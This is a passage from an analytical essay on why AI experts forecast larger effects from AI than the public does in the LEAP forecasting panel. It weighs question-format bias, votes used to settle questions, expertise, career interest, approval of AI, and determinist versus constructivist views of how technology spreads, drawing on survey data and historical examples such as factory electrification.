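Those questions may have their own bias. Murphy and colleagues had panelists forecast by dragging points on a chart, which continued from the latest figure where there was one. People who know little about a subject often stay close to a number they are shown. If the public did this more than the experts, its forecasts would be too low for every quantity that most people expect to grow, and those are the quantities for which its forecasts were lower than the experts'.

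The starting figures weren't always right either. Panelists read that generative AI assisted 2% of American working hours, a number from an early version of an economics paper. A later version implied about 4.1% for November 2024. Experts who already knew that AI was more widely used could have ignored the 2%, but most of the public presumably had no other information to rely on.

The researchers could test this by hiding the starting figure from half the panel. Until somebody does, it's reasonable to suspect the charts account for part of the gap on taxis, working hours and investment. They can't explain the gap on the Technological Richter Scale, because that question gave no starting level for AI in 2025.

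### Forecasting a vote

Three of LEAP's early questions are panel-judged, meaning that the panelists' own later answers will settle them. These questions cover the weaknesses of AI systems, the obstacles to adoption and the general pace of progress. For the question on pace, the researchers plan to hold the vote in December 2030, and the percentage choosing each scenario will be the correct answer.

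This lets the researchers score forecasts on subjects for which no official statistic exists. It also makes the forecasts hard to interpret. Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 5% chance. She expects 80% of the panel to recognise it if it happens, and 10% to choose "rapid" even if it doesn't, because people will always disagree about such things. Her best forecast of the vote is

0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 10% = 13.5%

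which is nearly three times the probability she gives to rapid progress itself.

This difference is why readers objected in November 2025, when LEAP's researchers were still reporting such forecasts as probabilities. In the corrected wording, the average expert expects 23% of LEAP panelists to say that rapid progress best matches the state of AI in 2030. The researchers defended the question format, partly because it lets them reward accuracy and partly because forecasts of peers' conclusions can be useful in themselves.

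Some panelists probably misread the question too. The researchers themselves mistook a forecast of a vote for the probability of an event, and panelists could have done the same after reading a thousand words on topics such as robots and prizewinning novels. At least one superforecaster later acknowledged making this mistake. Even panelists who tried to predict the vote had the wrong information about who would be voting, because the researchers told them that computer scientists made up 40% of the panel and economists 10%, when the eventual shares were about 22% and 20%. Murphy and colleagues dropped a different question, about AI in schools, after finding that panelists had understood it in opposite ways.

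Because panelists choose the scenario that "best matches" their expectations, someone who expects much less progress than the slow scenario describes would still have to choose it, as it is the lowest option. That scenario already includes household robots that can load a dishwasher in some modern homes, and AI that can do about half of all freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours.

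All this matters most for the public's surprisingly high forecast of rapid progress, 26% against the experts' 23%. The samples are large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation, but different assumptions about the vote could easily create a gap of three points. Suppose experts assume, like the panelist above, that 10% of the panel will choose "rapid" even if it doesn't happen. Their 23% would then correspond to a 19% chance of rapid progress:

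(23 − 10) ÷ (80 − 10) = 19%

If the public thinks experts get carried away, and expects 20% of them to choose "rapid" regardless, its 26% would correspond to only a 10% chance:

(26 − 20) ÷ (80 − 20) = 10%

The public would then think rapid progress *less* likely than the experts do. Careless answers could also produce the public's higher average, because people who split their answers evenly among three scenarios give each one 33%. If 29% of the public had done this and the rest had agreed with the experts, the public's average would be 26%. The higher average is therefore poor evidence that ordinary people expect more of the technology than experts do.

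The three panel-judged questions barely affect the broader tally of forecasts. They account for three of the 68 forecasts, and the public expected more on at least one of them. Of the remaining 65, the public expected less in 46 to 48, or 71% to 74%.

LEAP's 2026 question about artificial general intelligence avoids most of the problem. A panel still judges the outcome, but the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that a majority of panelists would agree that such a system exists. If the panelist who saw a 5% chance of rapid progress had faced a question of this kind, she could have answered 5%, because she expects a majority to choose "rapid" only if it happens.

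The criticism doesn't apply to the Technological Richter Scale question, because panelists were asked for their own probabilities and no vote will settle it. However, the form listed the LEAP panel as the "resolution body", and the question came immediately after the one about the pace of progress, so a few people may have tried to predict a vote anyway. If they did, experts and the public would have been forecasting the same panel's opinions, which would probably have brought their answers closer together.

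## Knowledge, professional interest and approval of AI

Experts know more about AI than most people do, many of them earn their living from it, and they generally approve of it more. Any of these differences could make their forecasts higher than the public's. Because the three usually occur together, comparing experts with the public can't separate their effects. That would require studying people who have one without the others.

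### Superforecasters as a test of knowledge

If experts expect more of AI because they follow the evidence, other people who study the evidence carefully should also expect more. LEAP's superforecasters are a good test of this because they spend twice as long on each survey as the experts do, and their reputations don't depend on AI being important. If experts' forecasts mostly reflected their careers or enthusiasm, superforecasters should agree with the public instead.

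In 2025 Murphy and colleagues found no significant difference between superforecasters and experts on 69% of the 68 forecasts. Superforecasters expected less progress on 18 forecasts (26%), including all six about driverless taxis, and more progress on three (4%), all about AI-discovered drugs in 2040.

The 69% figure overstates how similar the two groups were, because 60 superforecasters are too few to detect small differences. On drug sales in 2027, for example, a Cliff's delta of 0.14 between experts and superforecasters wasn't significant. The size of delta doesn't depend on how many people answered, so it allows a fairer comparison. Across all the forecasts, it was 9.8% between experts and superforecasters and 16% between experts and the public. The superforecasters were closer to the experts than the public was, but still differed from them.

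By the spring of 2026, the superforecasters had raised their forecasts on the Technological Richter Scale about twice as much as the experts had, while the public's forecasts had barely changed. This is the best evidence for the knowledge explanation. Everyone had access to nine months of news about AI, and the superforecasters, who have the best record of responding to news, moved closer to the experts.

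The superforecasters may have moved toward the experts' forecasts out of deference. LEAP published the experts' first forecasts in November 2025, so the superforecasters could have read them before answering again, and a good forecaster gives some weight to what specialists think. If that is why they moved, their second answers reflect the experts' reputation and add little independent evidence about AI.

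Superforecasters also aren't a neutral standard for judging how much experts exaggerate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that forecasters in a tournament that began in 2022 underestimated AI progress, and that superforecasters underestimated it most. When superforecasters give a lower number than experts, the superforecasters may be wrong.

Superforecasters do have a stake in one question, which is when AI will forecast better than they can. The Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panel this question and published the answers in February 2026. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment, the company that sells superforecasters' services, objected that "bullish" was the wrong word for them and argued that superforecasters working with AI get the best results. This stake would presumably lead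 superforecasters to play AI down, so it can't explain why they expect more of it than the public does.

### Would more information raise the public's forecasts?

The cleanest test of the knowledge explanation would be an experiment that briefed a random half of the public participants on recent progress in AI and checked whether their forecasts rose towards the experts'. LEAP isn't such an experiment, because everyone on the panel reads the same background material.

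The public forecast that the best AI system would score 50% on FrontierMath in 2030, while the experts forecast 75%. Both groups had just read that the best score so far was 19%, so ignorance of the current score can't explain the difference, though ignorance of the trend might. The 19% figure alone didn't show how fast scores were rising. One expert pointed out that the best score had been jumping by about five points every couple of months. At that rate, it would pass 50% in little more than a year and 75% in about two.

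But other experts knew the trend and drew the opposite conclusion. Murphy and colleagues report that those with low forecasts commonly thought the fastest progress was already over, as at the top of an S-shaped curve. Knowing more about AI therefore doesn't determine what someone will forecast. This would also complicate the experiment, because someone has to choose what goes into the briefing. A list of recent breakthroughs would probably raise people's forecasts and a list of broken promises about self-driving cars would probably lower them, but neither result would show what a well-informed public would think.

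The groups also differed widely in personal experience, another source of knowledge. In the 2024 surveys covered by Pew Research Center's *Artificial intelligence in daily life*, 98% of AI experts had used a chatbot, compared with 33% of American adults. Among users, 61% of the experts and 33% of the public found chatbots extremely or very helpful. Most experts (79%) thought Americans interact with AI several times a day or more, but only 27% of the public thought they themselves did.

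This last difference could affect answers on the Technological Richter Scale, because the question didn't specify where AI stood in 2025. An expert who thinks of the AI that ranks social media posts, filters spam and flags suspicious card payments will see AI as already affecting daily life, and will start higher on the scale than someone who thinks of AI as a chatbot she tried twice.

Experience with AI may not be enough to close the gap between expert and public forecasts. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 44% of adults used ChatGPT in February 2026, up from 34% a year earlier. Over roughly the same period, public participants in LEAP raised their average forecast by less than a tenth of a level. These are different samples, however, and people who volunteer for online forecasting studies may already have been using chatbots. Using a chatbot to look things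 up may also not teach people much about where AI is heading.

### The objection to the "knowledge deficit"

Researchers who study attitudes to science have long disputed this kind of explanation, which they call the knowledge deficit model. It assumes that people are wary of a technology because they don't understand it, and will accept it once someone explains it to them.

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) reviews mixed evidence on whether knowledge explains the gap. Lee and colleagues (2024) found that people with more education, and people who knew more about ChatGPT, saw AI as riskier. Siegrist and colleagues (2007) compared 375 laypeople with 46 experts on nanotechnology and concluded that the two groups differed in their values as well as in what they knew. But Brauner and colleagues also cite studies in which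 computer science students, and people with more technical skill, trusted AI more than others did.

Age differences in the United States fit the objection, since younger adults use ChatGPT more but are also more likely to expect AI to harm society. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 57% of adults under 50 used ChatGPT, compared with 28% of older adults. Yet 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on society, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over.

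All of this is about whether people who know more about AI like it more, so the objection doesn't apply to LEAP's gap, which is about whether they expect more of it. Somebody who learns how well AI can imitate her mother's voice may become more afraid of fraud and, for the same reason, raise her estimate of how much AI will change society. Lee's finding is compatible with better-informed people giving higher forecasts, and suggests only that they wouldn't be any happier about them.

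### People who work on AI

People who work in AI could give higher forecasts for two reasons. Those who expect AI to be enormously important are more likely to enter the field, and once they do, their salaries, grants and reputations grow with its importance. Either way, forecasts should be highest among people in the AI industry and lower among economists, most of whose jobs don't depend on AI's success.

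Murphy and colleagues compared every pair of LEAP's four fields on each of the 68 forecasts, for a total of 408 comparisons. Only 32 (7.8%) showed a significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. The researchers conclude that the data don't support the popular picture of sceptical economists and optimistic AI employees.

They add that comparisons between such small groups are less able to detect differences, and this is a bigger problem than it sounds. For two groups of *n* and *m* people, Cliff's delta is significant only if it exceeds roughly

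1.96 × √((*n* + *m* + 1) ÷ 3*nm*)

With 76 people from industry and 68 economists, a delta has to be about 0.19 to be statistically significant. The overall delta between experts and the public was 0.16. If people from industry had been that far above the economists, any single comparison would probably not have been significant.

The 408 comparisons are more informative taken together. If people from industry really had been 0.16 above each of the other three fields on every forecast, roughly 90 comparisons should have been significant. If their lead had been half as large, about 40 would have been, which isn't far from the actual 32. The forecasts overlap too much for these figures to be more than a guide. They suggest that people in industry don't expect much more than other experts do, though they may well expect slightly more.

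The comparison can't show the effect of anything the four fields have in common. All their members were interested enough in AI to accept an invitation to answer questions about it every month. If everyone interested in AI expects a lot of it, all four fields will give similarly high forecasts.

Superforecasters are more useful here because nobody chose them for an interest in AI. In 2025 the experts' average was 0.68 levels above the public's and 0.36 above the superforecasters'. If superforecasters represent what a diligent person with no career in AI would expect, careers could account for at most about half of the gap between experts and the public (0.36 ÷ 0.68 = 53%). The same calculation for 2026 gives about a fifth (0.17 ÷ 0.81 = 21%). These are upper limits because experts may also know things that superforecasters don't. But if superforecasters were partly copying the experts by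 2026, the 2026 limit is too low.

In Pew Research Center's *Public and expert predictions for AI’s next 20 years*, 63% of experts working for companies expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States, compared with 55% of those at universities. This 8-point gap is modest beside the 39-point gap between experts as a whole and the public. Employer mattered far more when the question was about the companies themselves, evidently because people judge their own industry more leniently. Of the university experts, 60% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of the company experts.

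The strongest support for the interest explanation comes from the heads of the leading AI companies, who have more to gain from AI's importance than almost anyone. Murphy and colleagues collected their predictions. In January 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. Most of LEAP's experts expected slower progress, and one called even the "rapid progress" scenario for 2030 "unhinged". But the heads of AI companies and many Anthropic employees also see new models months before anybody else. In the company's own survey, Anthropic employees' expectations were far above the public's. Because these people have both the strongest interest and the earliest information, their high forecasts fit the interest and knowledge explanations equally well.

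### The gap in approval

Experts and the public differ more in how much they like AI than in almost any of their forecasts. If people tend to expect less of what they dislike, this difference could explain much of the gap in forecasts.

Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* provides the most detailed evidence. In August 2024, Pew surveyed 5,410 adults from a panel it recruits by randomly sampling home addresses. Between August and October, it also surveyed 1,013 U.S.-based experts, found among authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences. Pew did not weight the experts' answers because nobody knows the make-up of the whole profession.

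| Share of each group, 2024 | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| AI will benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| Positive effect on the United States over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| Positive effect on the economy | 69% | 21% |
| Positive effect on medical care | 84% | 44% |
| Positive effect on elections | 11% | 9% |
| AI is very likely to make people more productive | 74% | 17% |
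| AI will lead to fewer jobs overall | 39% | 64% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs for truck drivers | 62% | 33% |
| AI will cause major harm to humans | 20% | 35% |

Two features of the survey might exaggerate the gap, but neither does so by much. Eileen Yam, who works on these surveys at Pew, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that Pew often offers "not sure" as an answer, and that about a fifth of the public chooses it on some questions. On AI's effect on the country, 16% of the public and 6% of the experts were unsure. Without them, 20% of the public and 60% of the experts were favourable, so the gap is still about 40 points. The experts were also mostly men, and male experts were much more favourable than female ones (63% against 36%). With equal numbers of each, about 50% of the experts would have been favourable. Female experts were still three times as likely to be favourable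 as women in general (12%).

The public's answers about jobs don't fit a general dislike of AI. The public was more worried than experts about jobs overall, and about teachers and doctors in particular, but was only half as likely to expect truck drivers to lose their jobs to AI. People who gave gloomy answers simply because they disliked AI should have been gloomy about truck drivers too. The experts probably had driverless vehicles in mind, which would fit LEAP's finding that experts expect more driverless taxis than the public does.

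In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panel how large AI's effects would be and whether they would be good. A positive effect on the United States was expected by 69.8% of superforecasters, 57.5% of experts and 42.0% of the public. Superforecasters nevertheless expected slightly smaller effects than experts did, so approval of AI did not determine how large an effect each group forecast.

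The panel's views on personal relationships also show that experts can expect AI to have a large effect that they don't welcome. About two thirds of experts (68.4%) and of the public (66.7%) thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, compared with about half of superforecasters (50.9%). The public was more pessimistic than experts about other abilities. For example, 58.3% of experts thought AI would make people better at making difficult decisions, but only 36.9% of the public agreed.

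### How much does LEAP's public like AI?

LEAP's public respondents appear to like AI much more than Americans in general do. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 16% expected AI to have a positive effect on society and 40% expected a negative one. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, the figures for the next decade were 17% and 42%. The positive share among LEAP's public respondents was 42%, far higher than in either survey. LEAP's experts were almost exactly as favourable as Pew's.

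Two thirds of LEAP's volunteers expected AI to damage relationships, compared with about half of Americans in Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), even though the volunteers may be unusually fond of technology. Perhaps they take sides more readily. People who have practised forecasting for weeks are less likely to pick "not sure", which raises the shares of both favourable and unfavourable answers.

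If LEAP's public participants approve of AI more than the country as a whole does, the approval explanation implies that the true gap between expert and public forecasts is wider than the published one.

### The polls of late 2026

Americans' opinion of AI has mostly been getting worse. Gallup (2026) found that it worsened in 2026, especially among young adults, after two years of improvement. In June 2026, Pew Research Center found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned, compared with 37% and 18% in 2021. Nearly all of the increase in concern came between 2022 and 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT. In December, *Americans' Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reported growing worry that AI is moving too fast and a rise in concern about education and the environment, driven by young adults.

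Survey results on approval of AI depend a lot on the answers people can choose from. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in each. He also found that many people choose a middle answer when a survey offers one, as 37% did in Pew's, which leaves few who choose the positive one. At least one poll is an exception to the pattern of mostly negative views. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found that 46% viewed AI favourably and 45% unfavourably in early October. The same pollster had found 42% and 51% a month earlier, so a single poll is weak evidence. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported that a majority called AI bad for society later in October.

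These polls don't suggest that people who dislike AI think it will be unimportant. In Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), 64% of adults held that view, which they would be unlikely to do if they expected AI to have little effect. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports both high expectations and growing concern. Karger and Kuusela (2026) asked which policies people would support in response to AI's economic effects. Experts strongly favoured targeted measures such as retraining, while the public also supported a job guarantee and a universal basic income. People may like those policies for other reasons, but few would think a technology on the level of the VCR called for them.

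Opinion of AI cooled between 2025 and 2026. If the approval explanation were right, the LEAP public's forecast of AI's impact should have fallen too, but it rose slightly. This also counts against the explanation, though only weakly, because both changes are small and come from different samples.

### Liking and expecting in Germany

Brauner and colleagues tested the connection more directly by asking the same people how likely they thought various developments were and how much they would welcome them. They wrote 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years, from "improves our health" to "destroys humanity". Each participant rated a random 15 for likelihood, personal risk, benefit and overall value. The researchers converted the six-point answers to a scale which, for likelihood, runs from −100 (certainly will not happen) to +100 (certainly will).

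The public sample was 1,100 German adults, approximately representative of the country. The experts were 119 AI researchers, most of them working in Germany. Brauner's team found them through its own contacts and through lists of recent authors and conference speakers. Some were fairly junior, and just over half described themselves as "well-informed" or having basic knowledge rather than as experts.

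| Average rating | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | +25 | +13 |
| Risk | +19 | +35 |
| Benefit | +15 | −5 |
| Overall value | −4 | −20 |

So the experts expected more and approved more, as in the United States. Their average for overall value is still slightly negative, partly because the list contains so many unpleasant statements. On this evidence alone, approval could easily explain the gap in expectations.

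Comparing individuals within each group makes it look much less likely that dislike of AI lowers the public's expectations. Experts who rated the developments more favourably also tended to think them more likely, with a correlation of *r* = 0.39 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match). Among the public, the correlation was almost zero, at 0.04. If dislike were lowering the public's expectations, the people who disliked AI most should have expected the least from it, but Germans who rated the developments unfavourably thought them about as likely as those who rated them favourably.

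Brauner and colleagues also checked, across the 71 statements, whether each group thought the more welcome developments were more likely. The correlation was 0.27 for experts and 0.05 for the public. This is the same pattern, but with only 71 statements the difference could be due to chance.

There is more behind the public's 0.04 than indifference. Members of the public who saw more *risk* in AI thought the developments more likely (*r* = 0.21), and so did those who saw more *benefit* (*r* = 0.14). The two perceptions are themselves strongly opposed (*r* = −0.64), because people who see great benefits usually see little risk, and so each partly hides the effect of the other. The published correlations are enough to separate them. Holding benefit constant, the standardised effect of risk on expected likelihood is

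(0.212 + 0.639 × 0.143) ÷ (1 − 0.639²) = 0.51

and holding risk constant, the effect of benefit is

(0.143 + 0.639 × 0.212) ÷ (1 − 0.639²) = 0.47

Fear and hope both raise expectations of AI by large and almost equal amounts, so they cancel out in a measure of overall approval. The Germans who expected little of AI were mostly those who saw neither much danger in it nor much use. Part of this pattern may come from some respondents choosing high numbers on every scale, which would make them appear to see high likelihood, risk and benefit. But that habit doesn't support the approval explanation, which requires fear to lower expectations.

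Experts who approve more of AI also tend to expect more from it, and the cause could run in either direction. Researchers who like AI may let their hopes affect their forecasts, or people who expect AI to be useful may come to like it and choose it as a career. If the first explanation is right, approval contributes to the gap by raising experts' forecasts without affecting the public's.

### Catastrophes and ordinary harms

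The ratings of individual statements show where the two groups' expectations differ:

| Likelihood that within ten years AI ... | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | +18 |
| leads to personal loneliness | −22 | +26 |
| is more intelligent than humans | −6 | +18 |
| drives cars independently | +60 | +69 |
| is misused by criminals | +91 | +68 |
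| prefers certain groups of people | +67 | +13 |
| destroys many jobs | +57 | +46 |
| raises our standard of living | +44 | +12 |
| improves our health | +69 | +20 |
| supports me as a helper in my tasks | +87 | +39 |

The public rated catastrophe as more likely than the experts did, but we would expect the opposite if people thought outcomes they disliked were less likely. Some of this difference is probably an artefact of the public's answers staying close to the middle of every scale. For example, its average rating for the *value* of AI destroying humanity was −43, when one might have expected close to −100. Participants had about ten minutes for 75 ratings, or roughly eight seconds each, and Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that they were measuring quick emotional reactions more than considered judgements. A group whose answers stay near the midpoint will seem to overestimate the chance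 of very unlikely events. That could account for much of the difference on the destruction of humanity, which the public still thought more unlikely than likely. It can't explain the answers about losing control of AI, because the two groups were on opposite sides of the midpoint.

The experts thought it more likely than the public did that criminals would misuse AI, that it would favour some groups of people over others, and that it would destroy many jobs. People who work with the technology can already observe these harms or easily foresee them. The public gave higher ratings than the experts did to loneliness and the harms found in science fiction. The difference lies in what people know about, or at least in what comes to mind when they hear "AI", and has little to do with whether they like it.

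One version of the approval explanation is still possible, in which dislike of AI lowers people's answers without lowering how much change they expect. Germans expected fewer of AI's benefits than the experts did, and more of some of its worst harms. A respondent with those expectations who read LEAP's "net impact" as benefits minus harms would choose a low level on the Technological Richter Scale, even if she thought AI would radically change society. The Forecasting Research Institute could check this with answers it already has, since its 2026 survey asked the same people about AI's impact and whether that impact would be good. If respondents read "net" this way, those who expect AI to be bad for the country should have rated it lower on the scale than other members of the public did.

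## Does technology or society decide how far AI spreads?

Two people who agree about what AI will be able to do in 2040 can still disagree about how much it will have changed the world. One may think that people reorganise their lives around any machine that works well and costs little, while the other thinks that managers, regulators, unions and customers decide how it is used. If experts tend to hold the first view and the public the second, the public would expect less impact from AI even if both groups agreed about what it will be able to do.

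### Determinism and constructivism

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to the result. In its strong form, people have little control over either process. On this view, somebody would have built a good steam engine sooner or later, and it would then have produced factories, wage labour and industrial cities whatever anyone thought of them. Karl Marx's remark that the hand mill gives you a society with feudal lords, and the steam mill one with industrial capitalists, is the best-known example, though scholars dispute how literally he meant it. In the weak form, a technology makes some outcomes much easier and others much harder, but laws, prices and customs still affect the pace of change and who benefits.

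A person can accept one claim without the other. Someone may think advanced AI is certain to arrive but that governments could keep it out of hospitals and schools. Someone else may think its arrival depends on whether a few companies are willing to keep spending, but that nobody could contain it afterwards. This explanation of the gap depends only on the claim about how society responds.

Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker made the case for social constructivism in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984), with the bicycle as their main example. The fashionable bicycle of the 1870s had an enormous front wheel and easily threw its rider over the handlebars. Athletic young men liked it because it was fast and took nerve to ride. Many women and older men considered it too dangerous for them to ride. Supporters of the air-filled tyre offered it as a cure for vibration, but racing cyclists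 didn't consider vibration a problem and laughed at the tyre until bicycles fitted with it began winning races. After that, nearly everyone could agree that it was a way to go faster.

By the end of the 1890s, the low "safety" bicycle with air tyres had more or less settled the argument about what a bicycle should be. Pinch and Bijker argue that this outcome, which looks like steady technical progress in hindsight, depended on whose complaints counted, because some riders enjoyed the danger of the earlier high-wheeled bicycles and didn't see it as a defect.

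LEAP's panelists disagree in much the same way about how many Americans will use AI companions every day in 2040. Murphy and colleagues report that many panelists with high forecasts expected loneliness to drive demand, while one sceptic thought people might see relying on a companion as "a kind of failure". Daily use will depend partly on whether people find these companions comforting or embarrassing.

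### Forty years to electrify the factory

The economic historian Paul David described how slowly electric power spread in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882. In 1899, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share took roughly two more decades to reach half, and the big improvement in manufacturing productivity came only in the 1920s.

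Factory buildings caused much of the delay. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a system of shafts, and belts carried the power from the shafts to the machines. Owners built upwards to keep every machine close to a shaft. Many of the first owners to electrify replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved some fuel but brought few other gains. The larger gains came from giving each machine its own small motor. Managers could then arrange the machines on one floor in the order of the work, and stop one without stopping the rest. But this usually required a new factory, and an owner whose old one was sound had little reason to tear it down. Architects and engineers also had to learn how to design the new factories, and power companies had to grow large enough to sell electricity cheaply.

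A determinist can point out that factories everywhere ended up electric, under very different governments, and that obstacles delayed this outcome without changing it. A constructivist can reply that the motor available in 1882 determined very little, because the benefits depended on later choices about buildings, working methods and the regulation of power companies. Both accounts fit the facts, since the determinist is describing the end result and the constructivist its timing and form. A forecast of AI's impact by 2040 depends on timing, so forecasters need the constructivist's details even if the determinist is right about the end result.

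The end of 2040 comes 18 years after the release of ChatGPT. Eighteen years after Edison opened his power station in 1882, electricity had hardly entered factories. A forecaster in 1882 would have been wise to place electricity at Level 7 or lower on Nate Silver's scale for the end of 1900, although it is now the standard example of Level 8. The comparison depends on the starting dates chosen, and AI has the advantage of spreading over an existing internet. Still, high confidence in Level 8 by 2040 requires AI to spread considerably faster than electricity did, or to matter more once it spreads.

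### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, apply this history to AI in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish inventing new AI methods from developing products, and both from the slower process of people and organisations changing their habits to use those products. They expect this last process to take decades, however quickly the methods improve. One of their examples is software for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's tests, but in a hospital it missed two thirds of cases.

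Narayanan and Kapoor count even major technologies such as electricity and the internet as "normal", so someone who agrees with them can expect AI to reach Level 8 eventually and still doubt that it will do so by 2040. They also explicitly reject technological determinism. Narayanan is a computer scientist who co-wrote LEAP's report, so the constructivist position has supporters among experts.

The writer Scott Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that doctors, lawyers and programmers had started using chatbots without waiting for their institutions to reorganise. They also argued that AI companies can use AI for AI research without new factories or permission from institutions such as hospitals. AI capabilities could then advance enormously before the rest of the economy had adjusted to the previous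 generation.

Narayanan and Kapoor respond to claims of fast adoption by arguing that having tried a chatbot is very different from using one for much of the working day. LEAP's researchers later relied on figures that support this, with generative AI assisting only a few per cent of American working hours in 2024, although a far larger share of people had tried it.

The disagreement is mainly about whether AI can also do the reorganising. Electric motors couldn't redesign factories, but some of LEAP's panelists expected AI to help companies install AI, until integration happened "almost seamlessly". Others noted that large companies' software projects already have a notoriously high failure rate, and one struggled to name any organisation that had successfully moved to working mostly with AI. The history of electrification suggests that even very capable systems could take decades to show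 their full effect, but it is a poor guide if AI becomes good at managing change inside organisations.

### Are the gaps larger for adoption?

Experts may predict AI's impact from its capabilities, while the public may give more weight to institutions, habits and people's refusal to use AI. If so, the two groups should disagree less about what AI will be able to do than about how widely people will use it.

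Percentage-point gaps are hard to compare across such different subjects, but one can convert them into time by finding the date when experts expect AI to reach the level that the public expects later. For example, experts forecast that generative AI will assist 8% of working hours at the end of 2027 and 18% at the end of 2030. This implies growth of about 31% a year, so they expect it to pass 10% around October 2028. The public expects 10% at the end of 2030, a little over two years later. The same calculation gives these lags for other forecasts:

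| Forecast | Subject | Public's forecast | When experts expect it | Public's lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless ride-hailing trips | Adoption | 12% at the end of 2030 | Mid-2029 | About 1½ years |
| AI-assisted working hours | Adoption | 10% at the end of 2030 | Late 2028 | About 2 years |
| Daily use of AI companions | Adoption | 20% at the start of 2041 | Early 2035 | About 6 years |
| FrontierMath score | Capability | 50% at the end of 2030 | Autumn 2028 | About 2 years |
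| Eight-hour software tasks | Capability | 2037 | 2030 | 7 years |

These estimates are rough because they assume steady growth between the experts' forecasts for different years. (For taxis, the 2027 value is the median of the experts' pooled distribution, about 7%.) Even so, the lags are not longer for adoption than for capability. For both kinds of question, the public's forecasts are a year or two behind the experts' on some questions and six or seven years behind on others.

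The FrontierMath forecasts are the hardest to reconcile with the hypothesis. An AI system can solve more mathematics problems without customers buying it, regulators approving it or employees changing their routines. If the public doubted only how society would respond to AI, its forecast should have matched the experts'.

A constructivist could reply that the score does depend on human choices, because companies decide how much money and talent to devote to mathematics. The public also expected less investment in AI than experts did, which would be consistent with slower progress on the test. But if a low forecast of what a machine can do also counts as a belief about society, the hypothesis becomes almost untestable, because no forecast could show that the public simply expects less from the technology.

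Some of LEAP's other results do fit the hypothesis. The public seems to see a weaker link than experts do between better AI and a changed world. This pattern appears in forecasts of deaths from infectious diseases and in the rough estimate of AI's chance of rivalling electricity without rapid progress, though that estimate depends on forecasts of a panel vote.

The more direct evidence goes against the hypothesis. LEAP asked explicitly about institutions, habits and refusal as possible reasons for slow AI adoption by 2030. The median expert thought that 30% to 35% of the expert panel would blame restrictive regulation and cultural resistance, and that 20% to 25% would blame a backlash over AI's effects on minds and the environment. The public gave similar answers to these questions. For the difficulty of integrating AI into companies, the kind of problem that delayed factory electrification,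 the public's median was half the experts'.

The question's wording weakens this test, but if ordinary people were thinking much more than experts about laws, unions and public refusal, these answers should show some sign of it. The hypothesis also doesn't explain why, in a later Forecasting Research Institute survey, the public expected tiny companies worth $10 billion slightly sooner than experts did. To succeed, those companies would need investors and customers to accept a radically new kind of company.

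### Do the gaps grow with time?

If institutions hold technology back, one might expect the gap between the two groups to grow for later dates. How long it should keep growing depends on whether institutions delay adoption or prevent it. Suppose experts expect the use of some AI product to follow an S-shaped curve:

Share of people using it = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.3 × (year − 2035)))

The public expects exactly the same curve five years later, because it thinks institutions are slow.

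| Year | Experts | Public | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 18.2% | 4.7% | 13.5 points |
| 2035 | 50.0% | 18.2% | 31.8 points |
| 2040 | 81.8% | 50.0% | 31.8 points |
| 2045 | 95.3% | 81.8% | 13.5 points |
| 2050 | 98.9% | 95.3% | 3.6 points |

If people only delay adopting a product, the gap widens, then closes as the slower curve catches up. Owners of old factory buildings, for example, delayed electrification but eventually adopted it. If people refuse the product for good, the public's curve levels off early and the gap stays open. A permanent gap would therefore be a better sign of strongly constructivist beliefs than a widening one.

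The gaps between expert and public forecasts in LEAP mostly widen with time. But few of the questions extend beyond 2030, and none of the adoption questions extend beyond early 2041, so they can't show whether the public expects people to adopt AI later or refuse it. The gap widens just as clearly on FrontierMath, where adoption plays no part. If one group expects slower growth than another, whether in capability or adoption, the gap between their forecasts will widen each year.

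On drug sales in 2027, it was the experts who deferred to an institution, the slow process of drug approval.

### Do the experts' fields matter?

If this hypothesis is right, LEAP's economists should expect slower adoption than its computer scientists do, because social scientists study how people and organisations respond to inventions. Murphy and colleagues found no such pattern, though the groups are too small to rule out a modest difference.

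Economists may also be the wrong social scientists for this test. Many of them think about adoption in terms of costs and profits, so they would expect companies to adopt anything profitable. The scholars who developed constructivism were mostly sociologists and historians of technology, and LEAP has no category for them. LEAP's policy researchers may include a few people with similar views. Some work at places such as AI Now and the Data & Society Research Institute, which study AI's social effects, but the published results don't include averages for individual employers.

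### What panelists wrote

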